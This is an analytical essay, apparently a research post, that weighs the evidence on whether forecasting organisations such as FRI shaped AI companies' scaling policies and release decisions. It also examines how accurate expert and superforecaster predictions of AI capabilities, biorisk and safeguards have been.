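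Several forecasters volunteered doubts about the impact of forecasting work. Rosenberg wrote that forecasting research had had far less impact than he had long hoped, and that he was uncertain whether it would have enough in future. One Swift Centre forecaster did not know whether FRI had been worth the money. Eli Lifland helps to run yearly surveys in which hundreds of people predict AI benchmark scores and company revenues. In the LessWrong discussion of the same post, he said that it was unclear to him how much impact the surveys had had. They were meant to show how fast AI was moving relative to people's expectations and to identify good forecasters, and he did not intend the predictions to guide important decisions directly.

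Newport made the strongest criticism in *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* (2026), where he wrote that funders had spent tens of millions of dollars on platforms and reports that almost no decision-makers read. He had asked dozens of policy officials about the reports. Most laughed and said they had no time, and others had never heard of the platforms. Newport has an interest in the argument, because he wants funders to spend less on research and more on the direct work with institutions that his organisation does. His examples also come mostly from the British government. Rosenberg thinks that leaders in AI are unusually interested in forecasts because they are comfortable with numbers and face so much uncertainty. If he is right, Newport's officials may be a poor guide to how AI companies behave.

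Newport also argues that decision-makers gain little from slightly more accurate probabilities, and that they gain more when two people in the same room discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart and have to explain why. An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, heard much the same while investigating a grant for a forecasting team at a security think tank. Most interviewees saw good forecasts almost as a by-product of writing useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open.

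If this is right, FRI could help a company's safety team even if nobody there used its numbers. But FRI would also be easier to replace, because a company can ask its own staff to write down probabilities and argue about them, without a panel of outside experts.

No frontier company appears to have said publicly that FRI or the Swift Centre changed its scaling policy. Rosenberg promised a longer account of FRI's impact but does not seem to have published it. If Anthropic's changelog, for example, included even one sentence naming a threshold that the company had revised because of FRI's forecasts, that would be better evidence than anything in the April exchange.

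### Poor policies, unchanged behaviour and bad advice

Critics of Rosenberg's claim about scaling policies replied that the policies are not very good, or that companies ignore them for profit. They also argued that the companies would probably "behave the same regardless" of FRI, and that FRI's advice had plausibly made the policies worse. The last two objections cannot both apply to the same decision, because advice that made a decision worse must have changed it.

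A policy can be poor even though an adviser improved it. If a policy prevents 20% of the expected harm and would have prevented 10% without FRI, it is still weak, but FRI has doubled its value. The case for advisers is weakened more if companies ignore their policies, because advice about a rule protects nobody unless the company follows it.

The claim that companies would have behaved the same without the advice is harder to answer, because it denies that the advice had any effect. Neither Rosenberg nor the critics supported their side with public evidence. The closest thing to evidence came from another writer on the forum, who described organisations that had ignored strikingly accurate forecasts of product demand, launch dates and budget overruns. Acting on those forecasts would have required managers to admit mistakes or give up some control. This is a good reason not to assume that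 an accurate forecast will change a decision. But these were ordinary business forecasts, and a company that asks for help with a risk it does not understand may be readier to listen.

The charge that FRI made the policies worse relied on its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. A critic said the superforecasters had put the chance of human extinction from AI at only 1%, which the critic called ludicrous. That figure was their estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100, so they were even less worried about AI than the critic supposed. The experts' average for extinction from any cause was 6%. If the superforecasters' estimates were far too low, a company that relied on them might well choose weaker safeguards than it needed. The critic acknowledged that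 the tournament might be out of date and that it was hard to judge FRI's advice without more details.

Rosenberg replied that FRI's work on scaling policies had mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks and the safeguards against them. He said superforecasters and experts had so far tended to agree on these topics. If so, FRI was probably not replacing worried experts' views with those of more relaxed generalists. But both groups could be wrong, so the strength of his reply depends on how accurate their forecasts are. Rosenberg added that FRI had finished private research on AI and cybersecurity and would soon publish some of it. Outsiders could then check whether later changes to companies' policies resemble what FRI had recommended or estimated.

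### The tournament and the call for benchmarks

FRI can discuss one case of influence fairly openly, although it influenced a philanthropic funder rather than an AI company. The tournament had also asked participants to predict how well AI models would do on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and they expected models to reach the top of most existing ones within a few years. Experts who were worried about AI gave the same forecasts as those who weren't for benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and academic knowledge. The two groups still disagreed about how dangerous AI was, so higher scores on these tests would do little to settle the argument.

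In November 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for more informative benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser. It wanted tasks that resembled real professional work, with the hardest taking a human expert at least a few hours. High scores were meant to make sceptics more open to the possibility of near-term catastrophe, and low scores to reassure worried experts somewhat. Open Philanthropy expected to pay between $300,000 and $3 million per project, and had made $25 million in grants by the time it closed the call in July 2024.

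Rosenberg says that the tournament "partially inspired" this call. His evidence is that FRI was told it had "played a role" in the call's conception and launch, and that the funder, Open Philanthropy, cited the tournament publicly. The citation is better evidence than a polite acknowledgement would be, because Open Philanthropy used the tournament to support its reasoning that debating the existing evidence doesn't produce much agreement and that harder, more realistic tests might change people's minds. The timing also fits, since the tournament took place about a year before the call.

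The tournament therefore very likely influenced the call. The remark that it "played a role" adds little to this, because a member of the funder's staff might say so if the tournament had given them the idea, or equally if it had supplied a good example for a plan already under way. People are also often generous when they tell colleagues how useful their work has been, and this remark came from a funder that had commissioned research from FRI and reached the public through FRI.

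Among its other reasons to act, Open Philanthropy cited the surprisingly rapid progress of models such as GPT-4, other researchers' criticisms of benchmarks, and its own conversations with AI researchers who expected agents to become extremely capable within years. Its presentation *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* adds that much regulation and self-regulation depends on capability tests, and raises the question of which capabilities to measure and how. Open Philanthropy gave two examples of the kind of work it wanted, a set of agent tasks that METR had already built and others that Anthropic had described in its scaling policy.

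If the funder had an 80% chance of making this call without the tournament and a 90% chance with it, FRI would have moved an expected $2.5 million (0.1 × $25 million) into benchmarks for agents. The value of that shift is what the money achieved there minus what it would have achieved elsewhere, which could be negative. Open Philanthropy considered whether better benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risk. Someone who weighed these differently would count FRI's influence as harmful.

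The case relates only indirectly to scaling policies. Companies need difficult tests to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so the grants may have helped them measure their models. Crediting FRI with a better decision at a company would also require evidence that the company used one of these benchmarks and acted differently because of the result.

### Private review by funders

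One commenter told Rosenberg that saying forecasting had informed a policy was not enough, and that nobody had shown whether the effect was good or bad. Rosenberg agreed. He said that, because of confidentiality, FRI had mainly shared its case studies with its funders and had them assess the value of the work. He hoped to publish more of them over time, with FRI's reasons for thinking the impact was positive.

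Unlike the public, funders can read the advice, ask what the company did next, and compare FRI with other organisations that want the same money. But a funder that has already given an organisation millions of dollars would like to believe it chose well, and FRI presumably decides which cases to write up.

This selection can easily mislead. An adviser might make 20 recommendations to companies that would have adopted 12 of them anyway and that reject the other eight. The adviser has changed nothing, but can still write up the three most impressive of the 12 as recommendations that the companies followed. A funder therefore needs to see the complete list, including the eight rejections, and to ask the companies' staff, without the adviser present, what they had planned before the advice. Rosenberg did not say whether FRI's funders do either, and confidentiality agreements might prevent them.

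The public mostly sees whether the grants continue, which is hard to interpret. Commenters on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* reported that Coefficient Giving had recently closed its Forecasting Fund, which granted $15.9 million in 2025. The closure may have been little more than a reorganisation, rather than a verdict on forecasting from a funder that knew more than outsiders do. One commenter expected other parts of Coefficient Giving to consider forecasting grants from then on, and Abramovitch himself doubted that its spending on them would fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027.

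Not everyone who works for a funder is convinced either. The Founders Pledge employee, speaking personally, thought effective altruists held forecasting in higher regard than the evidence justified, but did not share Abramovitch's view that enough time had passed to know whether the work had been useful.

Eva Vivalt, an economist involved in a platform that collects forecasts of research results, suggested that forecasters pool what they know about private projects to estimate how much of an organisation's spending is informed by forecasts and how far the forecasts shift it. She thought the vast majority of organisations interested in forecasting would do nothing substantive with it, but that some of them control enormous budgets. Since people in the field may be too optimistic, she offered to describe the situation privately to an outside observer.

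An observer who had never funded FRI would be a better judge than its funders, particularly if the observer published a summary. The observer could report, for example, that four of 15 projects changed a decision and three of those four strengthened a safeguard, without revealing any company's secrets. Readers would still have to trust the observer, but they would learn how often FRI failed as well as how often it succeeded.

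### Payments and citations

Another commenter thought that funders need not worry so much, because organisations with good reasons to spend their money well pay for a lot of forecasting. The commenter's example was AI companies paying FRI for forecasts to use in safety planning. Rosenberg's own account mentions partnerships but not payments. If companies do pay, this is some evidence that they expect to use the forecasts, and stronger evidence than praise would be. But the fee reflects what the advice is worth to the company. A company might pay for forecasts because they reassure regulators or help it avoid a delay, which would not necessarily make anyone else safer.

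Rosenberg also offered citations, which outsiders can check, as evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, the *AI Index* and reports from the research organisation RAND cite FRI prominently, as do the *New York Times*, *The Economist* and Bloomberg. FRI has set targets for increasing such citations.

Citations are a reasonable measure of how far FRI's published research reaches, but a poor measure of its influence on AI companies, which FRI says comes largely from confidential work. FRI might receive no citations for persuading a company to add an important safeguard, but hundreds for a striking forecast about jobs. If FRI takes its targets seriously, its staff could spend less time on the private work that Rosenberg considers so important.

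Looking at how people use FRI's research would be more useful than counting how often they mention it. Open Philanthropy relied on the tournament for part of its argument, so a reader can ask whether the argument would have worked without it. A newspaper article that mentions a forecast in passing doesn't allow that test. The most useful citation for judging FRI's influence on scaling policies would be one where a company gives an FRI estimate as one of its reasons for choosing a threshold or safeguard.

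## How accurate the advisers' forecasts have been

Rosenberg's critics thought FRI's advice had plausibly made scaling policies worse, partly because they thought FRI's forecasts of AI risk were far too low. No frontier company appears to have published its own estimates alongside a panel's, although a company could easily write down its estimates before reading the panel's and score both later. So outsiders have to compare the panels' forecasts with what happened, with other people's forecasts, and with simple rules such as assuming that a trend will continue.

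A company that replaces its own estimates with a panel's gains only if the panel is usually closer to the truth, but averaging the two can help even when the panel is less accurate. Suppose the true risk is 4%, the company says 2% and the panel says 8%. The panel is further off, but the average is 5%, which is closer than the company's own figure. If the panel had instead said 1%, averaging would have made the company's estimate worse. A mediocre panel can therefore help only if its mistakes differ from the company's.

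Outsiders can check some forecasts much sooner than others. If forecasters say that models will pass a certain test in 2030, outsiders will know by the end of that year whether they were right. They can rarely check an estimate of how much a safeguard reduces risk, because they see what happens with the safeguard or without it, but not both. They can almost never check the probability of a catastrophe, because nearly every forecaster expects most years to pass without one.

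### FRI's study of AI and epidemics

FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) covers all three kinds of forecast. FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Most of the experts had doctorates.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. FRI then asked for the same estimate in scenarios where large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) had gained a new ability by early 2026. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, and some other abilities had a similar effect. The generalists gave similar answers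 to the experts.

In a separate scenario, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if major economies also required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

Most of the experts expected the abilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent thought no model would match teams of virologists on a test until after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then ran this comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* reports that o3 scored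 43.8% on the test and beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. FRI thinks models had probably also reached another of the abilities, answering long-form questions about biological threats well.

The typical forecaster was therefore wrong by at least five years about when AI would gain an ability that the experts thought would make a deadly epidemic five times more likely.

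### Forecasts of AI progress

Rosenberg conceded in the April exchange that most forecasters seem to be substantially underestimating AI progress. He said he had been underwhelmed by how accurate typical experts and superforecasters were on the subject.

Some of the evidence comes from FRI's 2022 tournament, whose 169 participants answered 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. Even the participants' forecasts of rapid progress on benchmarks proved too slow. Four of the questions concerned AI progress, and this is how likely each group had thought the eventual results were:

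| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably do badly on all four, so multiplying the ratios together, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, would count one mistake four times. The results are good evidence that superforecasters in 2022 were too sceptical about AI, but much weaker evidence about whom to trust on other subjects. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic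 about green technology, for instance. The median superforecaster thought machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual participants forecast no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but FRI found no evidence that even the median beat the rule. The rule did well because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. But a company can extend a trend for free, so a panel it pays should have to show that its forecasts are more accurate.

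A company can now also ask an AI model for a forecast. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on FRI's benchmark of forecasting questions. Models may be less useful on conditional questions, which matter most for safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier, and that the experts its author consulted still rated top superforecasters higher.

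FRI has continued to test human forecasters through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, FRI asked how well the best model would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, as FRI acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

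A reader commented that the jump was less impressive than it looked, because the score covered only 15 problems. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, while GPT-5.2 solved five. One score on 15 problems is indeed a poor measure of AI's general abilities, but the panel was asked about the best single model, and the median expert's forecast was still far too low.

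In spring 2026, FRI asked the panel to forecast METR's 80% time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). That increase was more than four-fifths of what the median expert expected by the end of the year, with over seven months left. The forecasts may be hard to score, because METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure the longest time horizons.

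The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier mistakes. In the same survey, they expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

Forecasters probably underestimated how quickly AI would progress in cybersecurity as well. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) worked with FRI to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an "elite exploit" within three months. An elite exploit is an attack on widely used software that spreads without user action and gives the attacker extensive control. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters.

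Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Mythos was much better than earlier models at developing exploits. They do not think AI has reached the level in their question yet, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it. So the forecasters could have badly underestimated what the models could do and still be right about the date, because companies withheld dangerous models.

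Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Rosenberg made an exception for uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do something, and in the best-known of these, forecasters expected too much of AI. A company therefore can't reliably correct the forecasts by preparing for each ability a few years before the panel's date.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory with the necessary materials and very little instruction. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several mid-2025 LLMs, some without their biosecurity safeguards. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, which together represent much of the practical work of reconstructing a dangerous virus.

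FRI surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came in. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compare the forecasts with how many novices completed all three tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
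| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although the order usually stayed the same when FRI repeatedly resampled the answers. The virologists knew the most about the work but may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

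This does not show that companies should prefer superforecasters to experts on biology. In the tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to rapid AI progress and were further from the truth. In the trial, they again expected less of AI than experts did, but were closer. Forecasters who habitually expect little will look accurate whenever little happens, so separating skill from habit would take many more trials.

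The trial also leaves much uncertainty about AI's effect. If the two groups were nearly equal in size, the percentages correspond to about five successful novices without LLMs and four with them. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval puts the LLM users' success rate anywhere from about a fifth of the internet-only rate to nearly three times it. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the median forecast that 27% of the LLM users would succeed, but it doesn't rule out that the models doubled a novice's chances.

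Results are quite different for tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that LLMs can enable people with limited training in biology to perform such tasks at or above expert level. Both findings can be true, because someone who can answer a question about a failed experiment may still lack the practical skill to run an experiment.

FRI had also asked its respondents to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, it told them the trial's results and asked again. Among the 65 who replied, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly, but by their own figures 26 did, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. Most respondents evidently thought that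 the trial had little bearing on the risk, or had already allowed for the possibility that AI would help less than they expected.

The respondents' estimates of the risk also moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They may have learned something, or they may have drifted towards the group, as people tend to do. They became surprisingly confident about the next trial, even though they had just overestimated LLM users' success rate in the first trial by a factor of five. Their median forecast was that 7% of LLM users would succeed if Active Site repeated the experiment with 2026 models, and the middle half of the answers ranged only from 6% to 7.5%.

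### Estimates of catastrophic risk

The experts in the biorisk study put the risk of a deadly epidemic at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, but the later panel's answers give some reason to doubt that figure. By the time FRI surveyed that panel about the trial, o3 had already matched the virologists. If this had raised the risk to 1.5%, the panel's estimate for 2028 should have been close to that. Its median was 0.3% even before anyone knew the trial's results, although its question covered slightly more kinds of outbreak. The comparison is rough because the two panels had different mixes of members. But the earlier experts may well have pictured an AI much more capable than o3. If so, the test was easier for AI to pass than they assumed, and a pass was less cause for alarm.

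Waiting to see whether epidemics happen will hardly help to decide between the two estimates. The probability of a year without an epidemic is 99.7% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so each such year favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.01. It would take roughly 115 of these years to favour it by a factor of four. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by a factor of five, but that evidence would come too late to be much use.

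FRI found almost no correlation between how accurate the tournament's participants were on the 38 short-term questions with known answers and what they believed about long-term risks. Accuracy on those questions therefore gives little help in deciding whose views on long-term risks to trust. More answers will be known in 2030, and they may show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views.

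Forecasters can also agree about AI's progress and still disagree widely about its dangers. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot with FRI, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would reach three times its 2018–2024 pace for two years before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Yet the experts' median forecast for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration.

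This pilot was tiny, but its subject is close to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A company deciding how much protection to require at that threshold would get very different advice from the two groups. But both groups thought it would be weak evidence of a coming acceleration if AI beat humans at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research, partly because many of them already expected AI to do so by 2027. METR took this as some support for using longer tasks, which a company could do without accepting anyone's estimate of the danger.

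FRI's LEAP panel also forecast catastrophes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. Other forecasts in the survey can be checked sooner. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 in the slow scenario and $31 billion in the rapid one. The actual losses will be some evidence of how well the experts can link AI progress to ordinary harm, but very weak evidence about catastrophes, because fraudsters and mass killers face different obstacles.

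### Estimates of what safeguards achieve

In the biorisk study, AI added 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk in the influenza scenario, and the safeguards removed 0.85 points, about nine-tenths of the increase. An AI company should be careful about claiming this benefit for its own policy, because the 0.4% estimate assumes that governments make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders, which no AI company can bring about alone. The estimate is also based on the safeguards the experts had in mind, and a real filter may be easier to get round.

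Researchers could test parts of such an estimate. Active Site could repeat its trial with a third group whose models keep their safeguards, and measure how much the safeguards reduce any help the models give novices. Testers can also count how often they get past a filter. Each test would replace one of the forecasters' guesses with a measurement, though neither would measure the effect on epidemics.

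The evidence on safeguards against computer worms is even weaker. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents to suppose that AI could help hackers develop elite exploits and that anyone could download the models. Under those assumptions, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Forecasters can at least start from past cases, such as the NotPetya worm of 2017, which Halstead and Righetti estimate cost about $10 billion.

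The respondents then considered two safeguards. A company could keep its model private and guard it against misuse, or give trusted defenders a four-month head start before releasing the weights. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either safeguard would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed considerably about how much. Some doubted that four months would be long enough, and others expected skilled attackers to get round the protections on a private model. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so Halstead and Righetti describe their figures as order-of-magnitude guides. They conclude that companies should test for the ability and consider safeguards if it emerges. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle which safeguard to choose.

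### What an error would do to a threshold

Scaling policies depend least on forecasts of when a model will cross a capability threshold, which are the easiest forecasts to check. Once a model exists, the company can test whether it has crossed the threshold, so it needs a forecast of the date mainly to know when its safeguards must be ready. If the predicted date is too late, the threshold doesn't change, but the company may reach it unprepared and have to choose between delaying the release and releasing the model with weak protection. If the predicted date is too early, the company pays for safeguards before it needs them, which is usually a less serious mistake. Since forecasters have so often predicted dates that were too late, a company should prepare well before the median forecast date.

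Setting the threshold requires estimating how much harm a given ability would cause. Anthropic's policy calls for a strong argument on biological weapons, and a test score can support one, but somebody still has to judge what the score implies about real-world harm. If they underestimate the danger, the company will set the threshold too high and release harmful models without adequate safeguards, while an overestimate will make the threshold too low, so that the company's filters obstruct legitimate researchers for little benefit.

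FRI's own figures show how much can depend on this judgement. A company might require strong safeguards once a model's abilities add half a percentage point to the annual risk of a deadly epidemic. The median expert in the biorisk study estimated that a model matching the virologists adds 1.2 points, so o3 would have crossed that threshold by April 2025.

The company could instead rely on the forecasts about the laboratory trial. If a quarter of novices with LLMs succeeded, and only 5% without them, the median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. That increase of 0.4 points is still below the threshold. If half of those with LLMs succeeded, the estimate would rise by 1 point to 1.3%, and the increase would be well above the threshold. The added risk would therefore reach the threshold at a success rate somewhere between a quarter and a half. In the actual trial, 5.2% succeeded,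 and the same forecasters expect only 11% to succeed in 2030. Depending on which of FRI's surveys it used, the company would require strong safeguards from April 2025 or not until some time after 2030.

An error about safeguards would affect what the company does once a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose the company will release a model only if the total annual risk stays below 0.5%. The experts estimate the risk at 0.4% with the safeguards in the influenza scenario, so the company releases the model. If the safeguards remove only half of the risk that AI added, the true figure is about 0.78%. Counting each epidemic as 100,000 deaths, the mistake causes about 375 deaths a year in expectation, and the company could repeat it for decades without seeing an epidemic that would lead it to reconsider.

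## Release decisions where outside advice and the company's response are public

Accurate advice makes a release safer only if the company acts on it. In a few cases since 2023, part of the outside advice and part of the company's response are public. The companies agreed to publish most of this material, so the cases probably show them in a good light.

Outside advice can change how a company tests a model, which safeguards it adds, or when or whether it releases the model. Companies change their tests most readily, but a better test protects people only if its result could change the safeguards or the release decision.

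### GPT-4 and the forecasters

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would make AI companies race, lower their safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. It recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how different launch plans would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months or publicised GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3.

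OpenAI responded to the advice on publicity by writing that recent launches had shown the limits of keeping quiet, especially when a product gives people easy access to new abilities. It was probably referring to ChatGPT, which it had released as a low-key "research preview" in November 2022. It gave no reason for not waiting another six months.

But OpenAI did write that acceleration risk was "one of the reasons we spent six months" on safety work before the launch. Readers quoted this figure as eight months when GPT-4 launched, but the copy of the card that OpenAI now hosts gives six and adds in a footnote that some safety work began earlier. The hosted copy must be a later revision, because it mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released months after GPT-4. Both figures roughly fit the seven months between the end of training and the launch, but they don't show how long OpenAI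 would have waited without the forecasters.

The forecasts may have lengthened the wait, or OpenAI may have needed all of that time for testing and repairs. Suppose an investigator using process tracing starts 20% confident that the forecasts lengthened the wait. She thinks there is an 80% chance that OpenAI would cite racing as a reason for waiting if they had, and a 40% chance if they hadn't, since its Charter had expressed the same worry years earlier. Seeing OpenAI cite racing raises her confidence to 33%.

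She then considers that OpenAI never credits the forecasters with any delay. Holding back a valuable product on their advice would have made the company look responsible, so if it had done that, she would expect it to say so about half the time. Its silence brings her estimate that the forecasts lengthened the wait back down to 20%. OpenAI was also still attacking the launch version in its own tests on March 10, four days before the release. If it had finished testing and then held the model back to slow the race, there would probably have been a longer gap between the tests and the release. She puts the chance of such late testing at 60% if the forecasts lengthened the wait and 90% if they didn't, which lowers her estimate to 14%.

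Late testing is fairly weak evidence, because safety staff usually keep testing until a model is released. If OpenAI had delayed the release by a year, it could have reported safety work done throughout that time.

The date of the forecasts would be much better evidence, but OpenAI doesn't give it. "A further six months" most naturally means a delay until about September 2023, which OpenAI rejected. But if OpenAI consulted the forecasters in September 2022, when it might have been planning to launch that autumn, a further six months would have ended in March 2023, when it released the model. A dated copy of the questions would show which reading is right.

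The forecasters therefore had weak influence, in that OpenAI commissioned their predictions, considered them and published a summary. The public evidence that they changed when OpenAI released GPT-4 is poor, and there is none that they affected whether it did. It is also unclear whether a longer wait would have been better. ChatGPT came out while GPT-4 was still in testing and probably did more to start a race than GPT-4's launch date did. OpenAI has not said whether it asked forecasters about releasing ChatGPT.

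OpenAI gives a clearer account of how it used advice from more than 50 subject experts, who tried to get harmful answers from early versions of GPT-4. The experts identified risks that OpenAI then worked to reduce, and their evaluations helped it decide which automatic tests to build and judge which safeguards worked best. OpenAI doesn't say what it would have found without them, but the evidence that they changed the safeguards is much stronger than the evidence that the forecasters changed the release date.

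### The review of gpt-oss

A company can withdraw a chatbot or tighten its filters after launch, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI therefore tested deliberately dangerous versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, to check whether the model could reach the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. OpenAI gave them a draft paper, unpublished details of the training data and an hour to question the paper's authors.

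METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it marked as highly urgent. By its own count, OpenAI adopted these:

| Purpose of the recommendation | Adopted |
|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 5 of 7 |
| Running additional tests | 2 of 6 |
| Adding a safeguard | 0 of 1 |
| Providing other information | 1 of 3 |

That makes eight, although METR reports that OpenAI counted nine. The difference may come from a request for clear criteria for when a model has reached High. OpenAI listed the request as done, but METR considered it only partly addressed because OpenAI had not published the criteria.

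Some of the advice improved the experiments. OpenAI trained the model on more examples of faulty laboratory procedures, added a troubleshooting test whose questions were not online, and updated an old virology test. Other changes improved the reporting. For example, OpenAI stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have and separated the questions the model refused to answer from those it got wrong.

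According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), all the reviewers together made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as highly urgent. It explained why it had turned down the other three:

- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to run every test many times and keep the best attempts. OpenAI had done some of this already and expected little from doing the rest.
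- A reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, from the threshold decision because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that it measured something that no other test did.
- A reviewer proposed an adjustment for refusals, using answers from models whose weights are private. OpenAI expected to learn little, because those models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in questions.

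These are reasonable replies, and none of the three items was among METR's urgent six.

There is strong evidence that the review changed the tests. Many of the changes match particular recommendations, and OpenAI made them within weeks. It later confirmed that the reviewers' feedback had altered the final training process. But OpenAI concluded that even the dangerous versions did not reach High, and it released the weights.

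The review could have changed that verdict. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all but one of four biology tests, ProtocolQA, so METR thought that this test might determine whether a model counted as High. If better training had raised gpt-oss's ProtocolQA score above the experts', OpenAI might have had to classify it as High. The model would then have needed safeguards that users could not remove after downloading it, which may be impossible. Every version scored below the median expert's 42%. One of the repairs also worked in OpenAI's favour, because an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated what models could do.

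It is harder to judge how likely the review was to change the verdict. OpenAI described its classification as a holistic process. When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them. OpenAI also found that other companies' open models did nearly as well on most of the biology tests, and two more strong ones were released during its work. That gave it another reason to think that releasing gpt-oss would do little extra harm.

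Even a small chance of changing the verdict could have justified the review. Suppose there was a 5% chance that gpt-oss could be made dangerous enough to count as High, and that the review raised the tests' chance of detecting this from 60% to 80%. The review then had a 1% chance (0.05 × 0.2) of stopping a dangerous and irreversible release. That might well be worth a few weeks of METR's time, although in the other 99% of cases the record would look the same as it does now.

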